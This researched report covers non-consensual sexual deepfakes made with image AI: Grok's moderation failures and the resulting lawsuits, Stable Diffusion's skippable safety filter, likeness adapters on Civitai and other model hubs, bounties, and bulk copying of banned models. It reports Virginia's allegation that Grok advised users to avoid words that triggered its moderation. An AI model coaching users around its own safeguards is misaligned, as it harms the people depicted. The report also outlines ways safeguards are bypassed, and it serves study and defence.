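Restrictions announced in January did not end the problem. In February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user stated that the subject had not consented, a fact that a filter normally lacks. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, though some may have predated the restrictions. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), investigators for the state of Virginia later got inconsistent results from Grok's moderation, and say that the chatbot advised users to avoid the words that triggered the moderation. These tests show that Grok could still produce prohibited images, but not how often, and none repeats the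 January counts.

Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so many of the lawsuits now name SpaceX. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law, seeking civil penalties and a court order to stop the violations (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Both say that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon adds that offering the tool with such poor safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). More than a dozen individuals have also sued. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her, and the company has replied that obviously fictitious content cannot breach anyone's privacy.

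In July xAI also sued a South Carolina man already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026). By November the company was suing at least two people.

X's safety team responded on the day the two states sued. It said that people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). It also said that the company had acted promptly to tighten its protections, which should block any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

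Some users did work around Grok's safeguards, and on January 9 CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material. But the claim that users had to do this doesn't fit the large number of images on X, where Bouchaud found Grok making sexual pictures of teenagers in response to undisguised requests. It also doesn't fit the service's design. Musk wrote on January 14 that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow topless nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Grok therefore had to tell the two apart reliably, and when a user supplies a photo of someone in an office or at a wedding, the safest assumption is that the person is real.

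Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation on January 12 and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had by then narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, because X had fixed a fault that let users reach pornography without verifying their age. The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, when Vergnolle wrote about it. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week, and she asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

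## Downloadable models: safeguards removed and new subjects added

X cut Grok's output of revealing pictures within two weeks because it ran the generator and could change the filters for everyone at once. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Unlike Grok's users, they can run the model without its safety filter and add subjects that its developers left out. Neither method depends on the wording of a prompt, so a better prompt filter would not help.

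### A filter that users can leave out

Stable Diffusion's developers barely documented the filter they shipped with it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out how it operated and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter turns the finished picture into a list of numbers representing its content, then compares that list with similar lists for a set of unwanted concepts. It measures each match by cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the two lists, treated as vectors, get closer to pointing in the same direction. If the similarity to any concept passes a threshold, the user gets a black image.

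The filter runs after the model has made the picture, as a separate step in the surrounding software that users can skip. Making it more accurate, or extending it to the gore it ignored, therefore protects only people who leave it on. Such improvements still matter to a company that builds a drawing app on the model, and Rando and colleagues asked for open documentation partly so that such developers could understand the filter's limits and improve it.

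A filter can work on a downloadable model when someone other than the user runs it. The company OctoML once supplied the computing for pictures that people generated on Civitai's own site. After an investigation into abuse, OctoML put a filter on every image its service generated, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. A Civitai community manager warned users that the filter would probably block safe pictures too, and told them to take complaints to OctoML. People who run the same model at home can avoid that filter, so one that often blocks safe pictures gives even law-abiding users a reason to do without it.

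### What an adapter adds

An adapter trained on explicit pictures can undo a limit that developers built into a model's weights. Wang and colleagues list restoring removed concepts as a known kind of attack on image models. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) argue that cleaning up the huge datasets behind base models has only a limited effect on this problem, because people train adapters on small collections that they choose themselves and mostly don't disclose.

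An adapter can also add a new subject to a model, such as the face of a person who does not appear in its training data. No prompt could get a good likeness of that person from the base model. With an adapter, a user can target anyone whose photos they can collect.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that many uploaders trained a likeness adapter on as few as 20 photos, although some of the most popular adapters used around 200. It also cites a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. That figure comes from an online tutorial advertising how quick the process is, so it is probably a best case. But one person has to train an adapter only once, and everyone who downloads it afterwards can use it without training their own.

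A likeness adapter can be used to make sexual images even if it contains nothing sexual itself. Someone might train one on red-carpet portraits, while someone else publishes a model for lawful pornography with invented characters. A moderator who examined both files carefully might find that each complied with the rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Civitai made it easy to combine the two kinds of model, although its rules prohibited the resulting pictures. The prohibited image may first exist on a user's own computer, where the hub's moderators cannot see it.

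### Counting models of real people

To count the likeness models on offer, Hawkins and colleagues first collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". In an initial check, almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so the team counted them all as deepfake models. There were 34,439 by December 2024, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four fifths were LoRA adapters.

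Each model was downloaded about 430 times on average. The 100 most popular received just under a tenth of all downloads, so demand was spread well beyond a few popular models. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since one person may never open the file and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

Hugging Face had no equivalent tag, so the team compared the two hubs by searching both for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. Dropping those with few downloads left 15,349. The researchers then read the names and descriptions, looked up people they did not recognise, and excluded models that produced only cartoon versions of a character. They found about 2,080 deepfake models, 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. This is consistent with the larger count, because the search missed every model without Stable Diffusion or Flux in its name.

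The hubs' rules may partly explain the difference between them. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but had no clear rule against models that could make them. But Civitai was also the more obvious place to upload any image adapter, so the rules can't explain all of the difference.

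Better base models seem to have increased the supply of deepfake models. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Among the models the team labelled by hand, 29% of those based on Flux were deepfake models, compared with 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion.

Two other studies used a label that marks a model as depicting a real person. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, found 13,516 such models among the 87,042 on the site in December 2023. Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 among 221,304 adapters as of January 2025. Hawkins and colleagues had counted a similar number of celebrity tags the month before, so a total of roughly 34,000 is fairly secure. Models of real people made up about 15% of the collection in both years, so their number grew about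 as fast as the collection did.

A few people supplied many of the celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded them. One user had uploaded 975, while almost half had uploaded only one. Tips through Civitai are very unlikely to have motivated uploaders, because the 34,439 models together earned about $1,500, or roughly four cents each. Uploaders may have earned more elsewhere, since Wei and colleagues note that profiles can link to outside sites where supporters pay creators.

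Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). In an addition to its press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford team noted that the site had promised to remove all the models in the study. Civitai could delete its own copies but, as Wagner and Cetinic point out, not the ones people had already saved, so copies from the 14.9 million earlier downloads could still be used after the ban.

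### Whom the models depict

Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the deepfake models they labelled by hand depicted women, as did 97 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models. Of the other three, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the 97 women worked in film, television or music, while 14 performed in pornography and 13 were internet personalities.

"Celebrity" was a loose term. More than a thousand models also had a tag for Instagram, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Wei and colleagues call social media celebrities the most common victims, but their figures do not support this. They found 3,916 models of actresses and 441 of influencers and streamers. This gap is large even if some of the 1,663 people whose occupation they list as model are known mainly from Instagram.

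Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify the people depicted by likeness models by giving the models' names and tags to three language models. They kept an answer only if at least two language models agreed on the person and country and all three agreed on gender. This left 8,243 people, most often actors and most often associated with the United States, Britain or Japan. The second largest group was pornographic performers among women and public figures among men. The method can only recognise people with a public record, so it would miss private people even if models of them had been published.

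Still, the targets on the hubs were probably more famous than those on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, where most requests concerned people who were not famous. Far fewer people would use an adapter of someone's colleague than one of a film star, and publishing the colleague's adapter might alert them. Someone who wants pictures of a colleague has more reason to train an adapter privately, ask for help on a forum, or use a service that edits a single photo, and a count of public models would miss all of these.

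### What the labels say about sexual use

It is harder to establish how many of these models were meant for sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and Civitai banned suggestive images of real people, so openly sexual samples were unlikely to appear beside the models. They therefore looked for "red flags" in the information around each model: sexual tags, sexual words in the description, a suggestive username, or a subject who had appeared in pornography.

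Of the 34,439 celebrity models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy". About 9% had a tag showing that the subject performed in pornography, and fewer than 1% had the plainer tags "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, a label for explicit material). Some uploaders were direct in their descriptions, and one wrote that they had used explicit training pictures. Others mentioned pornography only to tell users not to make any.

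The tag "sexy" is the most common warning sign, but also the weakest. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman", including models of invented characters, compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man". It was no more common on celebrity models than on models of women in general. The tag reflects how the site's users describe women, but it is weak evidence of what they planned to do with a particular file. A subject's career in pornography is stronger evidence, although an uploader's purpose still has to be inferred from it.

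The absence of a sexual signal doesn't show that a model was harmless, either. In the hand-labelled set, only 257 of the roughly 2,080 deepfake models also counted as sexual, usually because of the subject's occupation. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders disguised the purpose of other models to stay within the hub's rules. Uploaders had good reason to, because a model with a bland description worked just as well and was less likely to attract a moderator's attention. The study therefore shows that thousands of likeness models carried some sexual signal, but not what share of all likeness models were used to make sexual images.

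Images posted on Civitai often list the models used to make them, so Wei and colleagues could compare how models were labelled with how people used them. They collected records of 2.7 million images and 87,042 models. Civitai had labelled 7,614 of the models (8.75%) as NSFW, but 88.4% of the explicit images came from models without that label. The label therefore did not reliably identify the models people used to make explicit images.

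The labelled models were only slightly overrepresented among the explicit images, producing at most about 12% of them compared with 9.5% of all images on the site. Removing every labelled model would have left the sources of at least about 88% of the explicit images in place.

The study's summary gives a lower figure, 37%, which is easy to mistake for the share of explicit images that came from unlabelled models. It counts only those made by giving an unlabelled model a prompt that OpenAI's moderation tool rated as sexual, which is the clearest case of people turning a general model to sexual use just by asking. Another 51% of the explicit images came from unlabelled models without a prompt that the tool had flagged.

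Several things could explain those images. About 1.2 million of the 2.7 million had no recorded prompt, and the study counted revealing clothes as well as nudity as explicit. Some models also produce nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai with a single neutral word for a woman, then with one for a man. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The two base models they tested for comparison, both versions of Stable Diffusion, showed the same bias less strongly. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can produce sexual images even when neither its label nor the user's prompt is sexual.

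An adapter's file sometimes contains better evidence of what the adapter was trained on than its label does. People who train adapters need a caption for each picture, which they usually let software write, and traces of these captions may remain in the finished file. Wagner and Cetinic looked for this text in the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning software for about 11,000. Most of these had captions that used an anime image board's vocabulary, which includes many sexual terms. About half of the models with readable captions contained at least one sexual term, and 5.6% contained words that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Because the software chose these words, they are evidence of what it detected in the training pictures, not of what the uploader intended. They are still useful to moderators, because an uploader who writes an innocent description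 may not think to remove them.

Most of the explicit images in these studies were not deepfakes, and Civitai allowed sexual images of invented adults. Wei and colleagues use "abusive" for both explicit and deepfake models, which makes their totals sound worse than they are. Among images made with models of people in the ten most often depicted occupations, Civitai had labelled about 10% as explicit. This percentage doesn't show how often people made explicit images privately, because the site prohibited users from posting such images of real people.

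### Two years of posted images

Wagner and Cetinic also collected the records of more than 40 million images and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues had seen part of this rise in their seven months of data.

Images of every kind increased quickly on the site, and explicit ones increased fastest. According to monthly figures from De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, the number of explicit images grew sixfold between October 2023 and April 2024, from about 224,000 to 1.35 million a month, while the number of milder ones nearly tripled, from about 182,000 to 502,000.

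The 80% figure calls for some caution because it depends on Civitai's own ratings. Software assigns many of them, and Wagner and Cetinic cite research showing that such software wrongly rates pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Women outnumbered men by six to one in a sample of about 40,000 images, so these errors would push the total up. The NSFW category also seems to include everything above the mildest of five rating levels, so it would include many pictures that are suggestive but not pornographic. But a constant error could not produce a rise from 41% to 80%, so the rise is more reliable than the 80% figure itself.

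Much of the change may be due to who used the site. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly had strict rules on explicit content, which may have led people who wanted it to use open-weight models instead. If so, Civitai's figures overstate the demand for explicit content among users of image generators in general. Wagner and Cetinic put more weight on the site's own incentives. Creators received tips and votes for popular work, and Wei and colleagues found that explicit models averaged more than three times as many downloads as others. Both explanations could be true, and none of the studies followed individual users to see whether they arrived wanting explicit pictures or began making them later.

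In the 2023 data, a model of a real person averaged 582 downloads, compared with 1,539 for other models and 3,843 for explicit ones. This suggests that each likeness model served a fairly small group, though with tens of thousands of such models, the total number of downloads was still large. Users also posted fewer pictures made with likeness models, but that count is a weaker measure of interest because the ban on sexual images of real people would have reduced it anyway.

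### Prompts that hide nothing

A prompt posted on a jailbreaking forum may conceal what the user wants, because it has to get past a filter. Someone running a model at home has no filter to get past, and a vague description makes the picture worse, so a prompt posted on a model hub is more likely to show what the user wants.

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues examined 6.1 million different prompts by splitting each one at its commas and grouping the 19,000 or so most common phrases by meaning. Users described bodies, nudity and sexual poses in plain and often anatomical terms, and named the artists whose style they wanted to copy. They put the effort into picture quality that forum users put into getting past filters. The most common phrases were "masterpiece" and "best quality", and many users added a second prompt listing things to avoid, most often faults such as bad anatomy, watermarks and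 blur.

Wei and colleagues ran about 1.5 million Civitai prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to be sexual. The average was 0.286, and the tool flagged 27% of the prompts. In similar collections from Midjourney, a hosted service, and from Stable Diffusion's chat server, the averages were 0.007 and 0.005. Much of this gap must reflect what people on each service wanted. Some of it may reflect disguise, because the tool gives low scores to sexual requests worded to look innocent. Prompts from a filtered service can therefore understate demand for sexual images, a problem that largely doesn't affect Civitai's prompts.

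These records are therefore good evidence of what people wanted and what others supplied, but they contain little about how people defeat filters. A study that treated every explicit prompt on a model hub as a jailbreak would count millions of jailbreaks where there was no safeguard to defeat. When users of the hub did hide something, they were hiding it from the hub's moderators. Wagner and Cetinic had to convert disguised spellings in the file names of likeness models back into ordinary letters before their software could identify the people depicted.

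## How model hubs keep supplying what they ban

Model hubs rely mainly on moderators to find and remove models that break their rules. Moderators usually reach a model after people have started downloading it, and anyone who has the file can upload it somewhere else. Civitai made its moderators' job harder in 2023 by opening a market where users could pay others to make new models.

### Hiring someone to make a model

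Civitai calls these paid requests bounties. A user describes what they want, usually adds example images, and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which sold at 1,000 to the dollar. Other users submit entries, and the requester pays for one or more favorites. This lets someone who doesn't know how to train an adapter hire someone who does.

Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. Few people would download a model of her, so a skilled stranger would have little reason to make one without the reward.

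In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analysed 4,847 bounties posted between October 15, 2023 and January 30, 2025. Requesters had awarded 84.1% of them by the time the team collected the data. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, where most makers worked for praise, fewer than a quarter of requests got a visible reply. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that requests offering money are much more likely to succeed.

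The bounties were small, averaging $6.00 for adult content and $5.30 for the rest, and totaled about $27,000. Ghosh and colleagues treat these sums as minimums because some requesters discussed in the comments paying additional entrants outside the system. The average adult-content bounty was still about 150 times what the average celebrity model on Civitai earned in tips.

About 62% of the bounties asked for an adapter and 30% for finished images. People who never paid for an adapter can later use it too.

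By Civitai's ratings, 43% of the bounties were for adult content. The team counted a bounty as adult if at least one of its example images was rated R or higher, and R covers partial nudity and graphic violence as well as sex. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sexual content in only 23% of the bounties that had images. But some requesters asked for explicit material in words and attached tame pictures, and counting those bounties raised the adult share to 48%. That share grew over time and passed half of each week's bounties in September 2024.

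Deepfakes were a much smaller category, with 323 requests. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men, and actors were by far the largest occupational group. The team classified only 24 as adult, but that describes the request, not what the buyer did with the result.

In four cases, the requester said the person to be depicted was themselves or their spouse. One of them said the example images showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could check his claim, and the site gave the woman no way to confirm it.

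On Civitai, the most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake bounties, compared with 53% of the safe-for-work bounties and 49% of the adult ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally often and 1 when one person posts everything, was 0.45 for deepfakes, 0.41 for safe-for-work requests and 0.37 for adult ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that hubs could look first at accounts that make frequent requests. That seems sensible, but requests are only moderately concentrated. If Civitai had banned the most active fifth, about 44% of the deepfake requests would have remained.

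Civitai's safeguard at the time was a notice on the bounty page that limited the results to work-safe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the safe-for-work deepfake bounties but only 14 of the 24 adult ones (58.3%). The adult sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Civitai hasn't published how it assigns the notice. If it relied on requesters to declare that their subject was real, those who wanted explicit pictures had a reason not to.

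In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues note that both kinds of request were still on the site when they wrote. For the nine months after the ban, the rules barred users from requesting a model of a real person but still allowed them to upload or download one.

### What eight hubs had on offer

Wang and colleagues searched eight model hubs for 99 terms taken from the hubs' own policies, then had a language model classify the results. By May 31, 2026, they had found 23,947 models advertised for a prohibited or restricted use. Sex and nudity accounted for 75.74% of them, intellectual property infringement for 37.85% and violence for 3.91%, with many models in more than one category. The language model classified 1,105 as placing minors in sexual contexts and 935 as likenesses of real people. The likeness count is far below the tens of thousands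 found in earlier studies, probably because Civitai had removed most of its likeness models by then.

The count includes any model whose content is restricted by at least one hub. Sexualised poses are the largest group, at 17,499 models, but only three of the seven hubs with written policies restrict them. Many of these models therefore broke no rule on the hub where they were posted.

The team also counted every version and copy separately, so the 23,947 listings represent a smaller number of different models. Four of the hubs had themselves copied 9,760 of the listings (40.76%) from other hubs, most often from Civitai. A single archive held 8,318 of these copies, and everything the team found there came from elsewhere. Hubs copy models to have more to offer, so a model can spread without its maker doing anything.

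Some makers helped users find other copies of their models. About 9% of the listings linked to the same model on another hub, so users had somewhere to go if one copy disappeared. Others resented the copying. Four developers filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases that had nothing to do with the models. They could search for the phrases to find unauthorised copies, and the phrases might also get a copy removed from any hub that moderates political content strictly.

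### Civitai's new rules and the copying that followed

On April 23, 2025, Civitai banned themes including incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the companies that handled the site's card payments had demanded changes. Civitai did not yet ban models of real people, but it made them harder to find and stopped people from earning money from them.

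The next day, a very large number of Civitai models appeared on the archive. April 2025 was the busiest month in Wang and colleagues' data, which goes back to October 2022. The archive held 61.87% of that month's new listings, and 78.91% of those arrived on April 24.

Because the surge was confined to one day, it looks much more like bulk copying by the archive or its contributors than like thousands of separate decisions to move. "Migration" therefore seems to be the wrong word for it, though the paper uses that term and suggests that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. Developers also did not leave Civitai, where the number of new models in the study went from 451 in April to 446 in May.

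Those two numbers show that the rule change did not drive uploaders away, but they are weak evidence that uploaders ignored it. The April rules banned particular themes and left most adult content alone, so most of the models in the study were allowed on Civitai in both March and May. A count limited to the newly banned themes would be a better test, but the paper doesn't give one. The figures would also exclude anything Civitai had taken down before the team searched the site.

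Pressure from payment companies continued. In May, Civitai told users that it would pause card payments from May 23, which would stop them from buying Buzz or starting memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, banned every model and image based on a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, "regardless of context or rating". Civitai described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

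This rule was far better than the old one because it covered adapters as well as pictures, and moderators no longer had to guess what an adapter was for. They still had to recognise that its subject was a real person, which remained very hard with private individuals.

A group formed on the chat service Discord to save the models earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would have to change, and it sped up its work once the ban was public. Civitai had said that uploaders would keep access to their models for a short time before it removed them. Such a warning is fair to people who had followed the old rules, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

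In July 2025, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were available on another large hub. The reporter started from a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic supplied. By then the group had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for uploading models in batches. They gave the files generic names, so visitors to the hub could not tell that a file reproduced anyone's face or find it by searching for a celebrity's name. Users relied on an outside index to identify the files.

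Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the copies the reporter found amount to about a tenth of them. The real share is probably higher, since some copies may not be listed in any index. But there is no evidence that the group saved most of what Civitai deleted, and anyone who wanted the rest had to know someone who had kept a copy or train a new adapter. The ban still did some good, particularly for the less famous women among the targets, whose models fewer people would have bothered to save.

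Finding another host was also getting harder. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes a second hub that "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason Civitai had. Payment companies could push several hubs in the same direction at once, which no single hub's moderators can do. Payment companies had far less influence over an archive that volunteers filled.

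### How the archive stays supplied

The archive works mainly as an index. It records each model's description and sample images and links to copies of the file on other sites, with an average of nearly two sources per model. It publishes no content policy or procedure for requesting removal. Of the 8,318 listings that Wang and colleagues found there, 997, or 11.99%, were gone from Civitai but still available through the archive. The other 88% were still on Civitai, which shows that most of this copying was a precaution against a future ban.

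Many of the files are stored on another hub, in folders that any user can create. The team traced 3,820 files to 942 of these folders. Two folders held an identical set of 9,982 files, just under the hub's limit of 10,000. Four fifths of the 942 folders had a blank or missing description. The hub relies heavily on users to report bad material, but a user who opens a folder of numbered files with no description sees nothing to report. Only 11.68% of the folders had the hub's warning label for mature content.

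Only 424 accounts had uploaded all those files, so a hub that wanted to moderate them could start with a short list. It could also compare its files with those that other hubs have removed, because a file's digital fingerprint stays the same when the file is renamed. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share these fingerprints. The 2025 episode suggests that this would catch many copies, since one reporter with a spreadsheet found thousands from the outside. Fingerprints would not catch a retrained model or one that no hub had removed before.

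Disguised wording was a minor matter by comparison. The team found only 66 models with deliberately misspelled sensitive terms in their names. But it had searched for models using the ordinary spellings, so it would have missed many whose names were thoroughly disguised.

### What the specialised models can do

Wang and colleagues tested a sample of models to see whether they worked as advertised on the hubs. They took up to 11 models for each of their 17 subcategories, 170 in all, plus the 18 base models these were made from. They gave each model the same 34 harmful prompts, two per subcategory. A separate AI model scored every picture for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 100 images.

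The base models averaged 3.07. The specialised models scored only slightly higher across all 34 prompts, at 3.12, but averaged 3.42 on the prompts that matched their advertised purpose. Many of them come with a trigger, a word or phrase that activates what the model has learned. With the trigger added, the score on matching prompts reached 3.49.

The models do roughly what their makers advertise, but the average gain is only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The base models already scored well above the bottom of that scale, which suggests that their developers' efforts to leave out harmful material had only partly worked. The test also understates what some of the specialised models add, because the prompts came from a general collection and the score measures how harmful a picture is, not whether it looks like a particular person. An adapter made to reproduce someone's face would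 score no higher for doing so perfectly.

Triggers also create a problem for input filters. About 27% of the triggers in the study had little relation in meaning to the model's description or its harmful purpose, so a filter that reads only the prompt cannot infer that purpose from the trigger.

Only 45 models included the standard safety module that developers can distribute with Stable Diffusion and similar models, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off. The 45 amount to about 4% of the 1,141 complete models in the collection. That percentage excludes the other 22,806 models because they were adapters, which run inside someone else's software.

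Even if they had all kept the module, it might not have made much difference. In a second test, Wang and colleagues ran six of the models with five different safety methods. The standard module reacted to only 16.67% of the harmful prompts, partly because it mainly detects sexual content and the prompts covered every category. The four newer methods reacted to between 87.75% and 96.08%, and the best of them cut the average harmfulness score from 3.38 to 2.19. A company running these models on its own computers could therefore make them considerably safer. However, every prompt in this test was harmful, so the results don't show how many ordinary pictures the newer methods would spoil.

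### Commissions outside the hubs

Moderators can at least read bounties, because they are posted on the hub. Many developers do business elsewhere and use their free models as advertising. Wang and colleagues found external links on 5,405 of the listings. These led most often to sites where supporters pay for access, and where developers sold fuller versions of their models, sets of images and custom training. One developer's shop had recorded more than 3,000 payments.

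The team grouped models that shared links or contact details, or that linked directly to each other. This produced 398 groups, and two experts who checked 100 of them judged 96% correct. The largest group had 668 models on three hubs, nearly all linking to the same two public documents. One was an order form with prices for 649 characters and art styles, and the other was a list of 914 completed commissions. The models were mainly pornographic or copied characters from films, games and comics, so this was not a deepfake business. But sellers could offer real people's faces in the same way, with only a link appearing on the hub.

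A smaller group of 40 models advertised an AI service for creating social media accounts in bulk and building up their followings. The service's sellers used pornographic and deepfake models to attract customers.

Buyers who want a likeness don't always have to supply photos. The team found 16 deepfake models of named online creators that, according to their descriptions, were trained on pictures from the creators' own social media accounts. In at least one case, the sources included a subscription site where the woman sold her pictures. Selling photographs of herself to subscribers is very different from agreeing to let strangers generate new ones.

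### Banned models as a hosted service

Users don't have to run a model at home, because two companies offer models as a hosted service. Together they offered 3,930 of the models in the study, and one company offered all but two of those. About 59% of the hosted models came from Civitai and 39% from the archive. They included 151 models of real people and 136 that the study had classified as sexualising minors.

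Wang and colleagues searched the companies' catalogues but did not report what filters the companies use, so some of these models may produce much tamer pictures there than on a user's own computer. It is also unknown how often customers use them. The catalogues do show that these companies took on models that at least one hub's rules would restrict, including some that anyone reading the description could have recognised as a problem.

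The team also found 1,102 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used 216 of the models. The largest group was general tools for building image workflows, and others were for research or for training models. Only 15 were designed for a harmful service. Five of those were sexual chatbots, and at least one of these included characters described as minors.

### Civitai's rules in 2026

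Civitai responded to the payment companies by splitting its site in two. It first offered a filtered, safe-for-work view, then turned that view into a full site with its own currency, which people could buy by card. By autumn 2026 it was running one site for general audiences and another for adult material, each with its own terms.

The division applies more to how models are presented than to the models themselves. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), in November 2026 Civitai let uploaders give a model a different title, description and cover on each site, while the files stayed the same. Civitai checks the general site's version for mature content. But most of the explicit images that Wei and colleagues studied came from models without an adult label, so a moderator can infer little from a clean title and cover about what people will make with the file.

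In September 2026, about 17 months after banning sexual content involving mind-altered states, Civitai dropped that rule on the adult site, though it still prohibits drugs in sexual content and anything non-consensual. In October it tightened its rules on minors, adding an explicit ban on violence against them to the terms of both the adult and general sites. On the general site, it also replaced a vague line about harmful situations with a ban on sexual content involving minors in any style.

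The same month, Civitai began refusing model files that were already live under another creator's name and removing copies it found when scanning uploads. It also stopped users from winning a bounty with someone else's model. These changes were evidently meant to protect creators from theft, but a hub that can recognise a copied file at upload can presumably recognise a banned one too. The technical part of what Wang and colleagues recommend therefore already exists on the biggest source of copied models. Hubs still have no agreement to exchange lists, and an archive without a content policy has no reason to sign one.

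Paid requests have become a larger part of the site. On November 20, 2026, Releasebot recorded a new service that lets users hire a particular creator to make an adapter or a video. Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work, then pays the creator 48 hours later. This reassures buyers who might otherwise be reluctant to pay a stranger. Civitai could also withhold the payment if the order turned out to be for a real person's face.

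## How far the public record can be trusted

A single picture posted on a forum can show that a safeguard failed once, but not that such failures are common, that users can rely on them, or that they hurt anyone. People cite forum posts, image records and download counts for all of these claims, although each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What public traces supply |
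|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One confirmed case, with the prompt, picture, service and date | Often enough, if the post identifies the generator |
| Failures are common | The number of failures and the total number of requests | The failures that people posted, but almost never the total |
| A method works reliably | Repeated tries of the same request, including refusals | Mostly successes, plus some complaints |
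| Failures cause harm | What happened to the people depicted | Posters' own remarks, and nothing from download counts |

Even the existence of a failure can be hard to establish. Millions of people saw the sexual images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, and it is still not certain which generator made them. Grok's replies on X are better evidence because the request and the picture appear together. But samples of those replies include only the pictures Grok posted, not all the requests it received, so they don't show how often it refused.

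Nobody can work out from forum posts how often an image generator blocks or rewrites prompts, because a wording that worked the first time looks the same as one that worked on the fiftieth attempt. Measuring that rate takes a different kind of study. Greene et al. (2025) tracked several image generators for 18 weeks around the 2024 US election, using a common set of requests based on headlines about leading politicians. According to Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, the team measured how often each generator blocked or rewrote the prompts.

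A download count can't show whether anyone shared a picture or what happened to the person in it, so evidence of harm has to come from the people affected. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) hears from many children and families harmed by the use of AI.

### Which way the biases run

Public traces tend to understate how much prohibited material exists and overstate how easily any one method produces it.

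The overstatement comes mainly from people posting their successes and not their failures. Suppose a wording works once in 50 tries, and 100 forum members try it three times each. About six pictures appear in the thread and the 294 or so refusals mostly go unmentioned, so the wording looks dependable. Boards where people request pictures have the opposite problem, because a maker may reply privately and the request looks unanswered.

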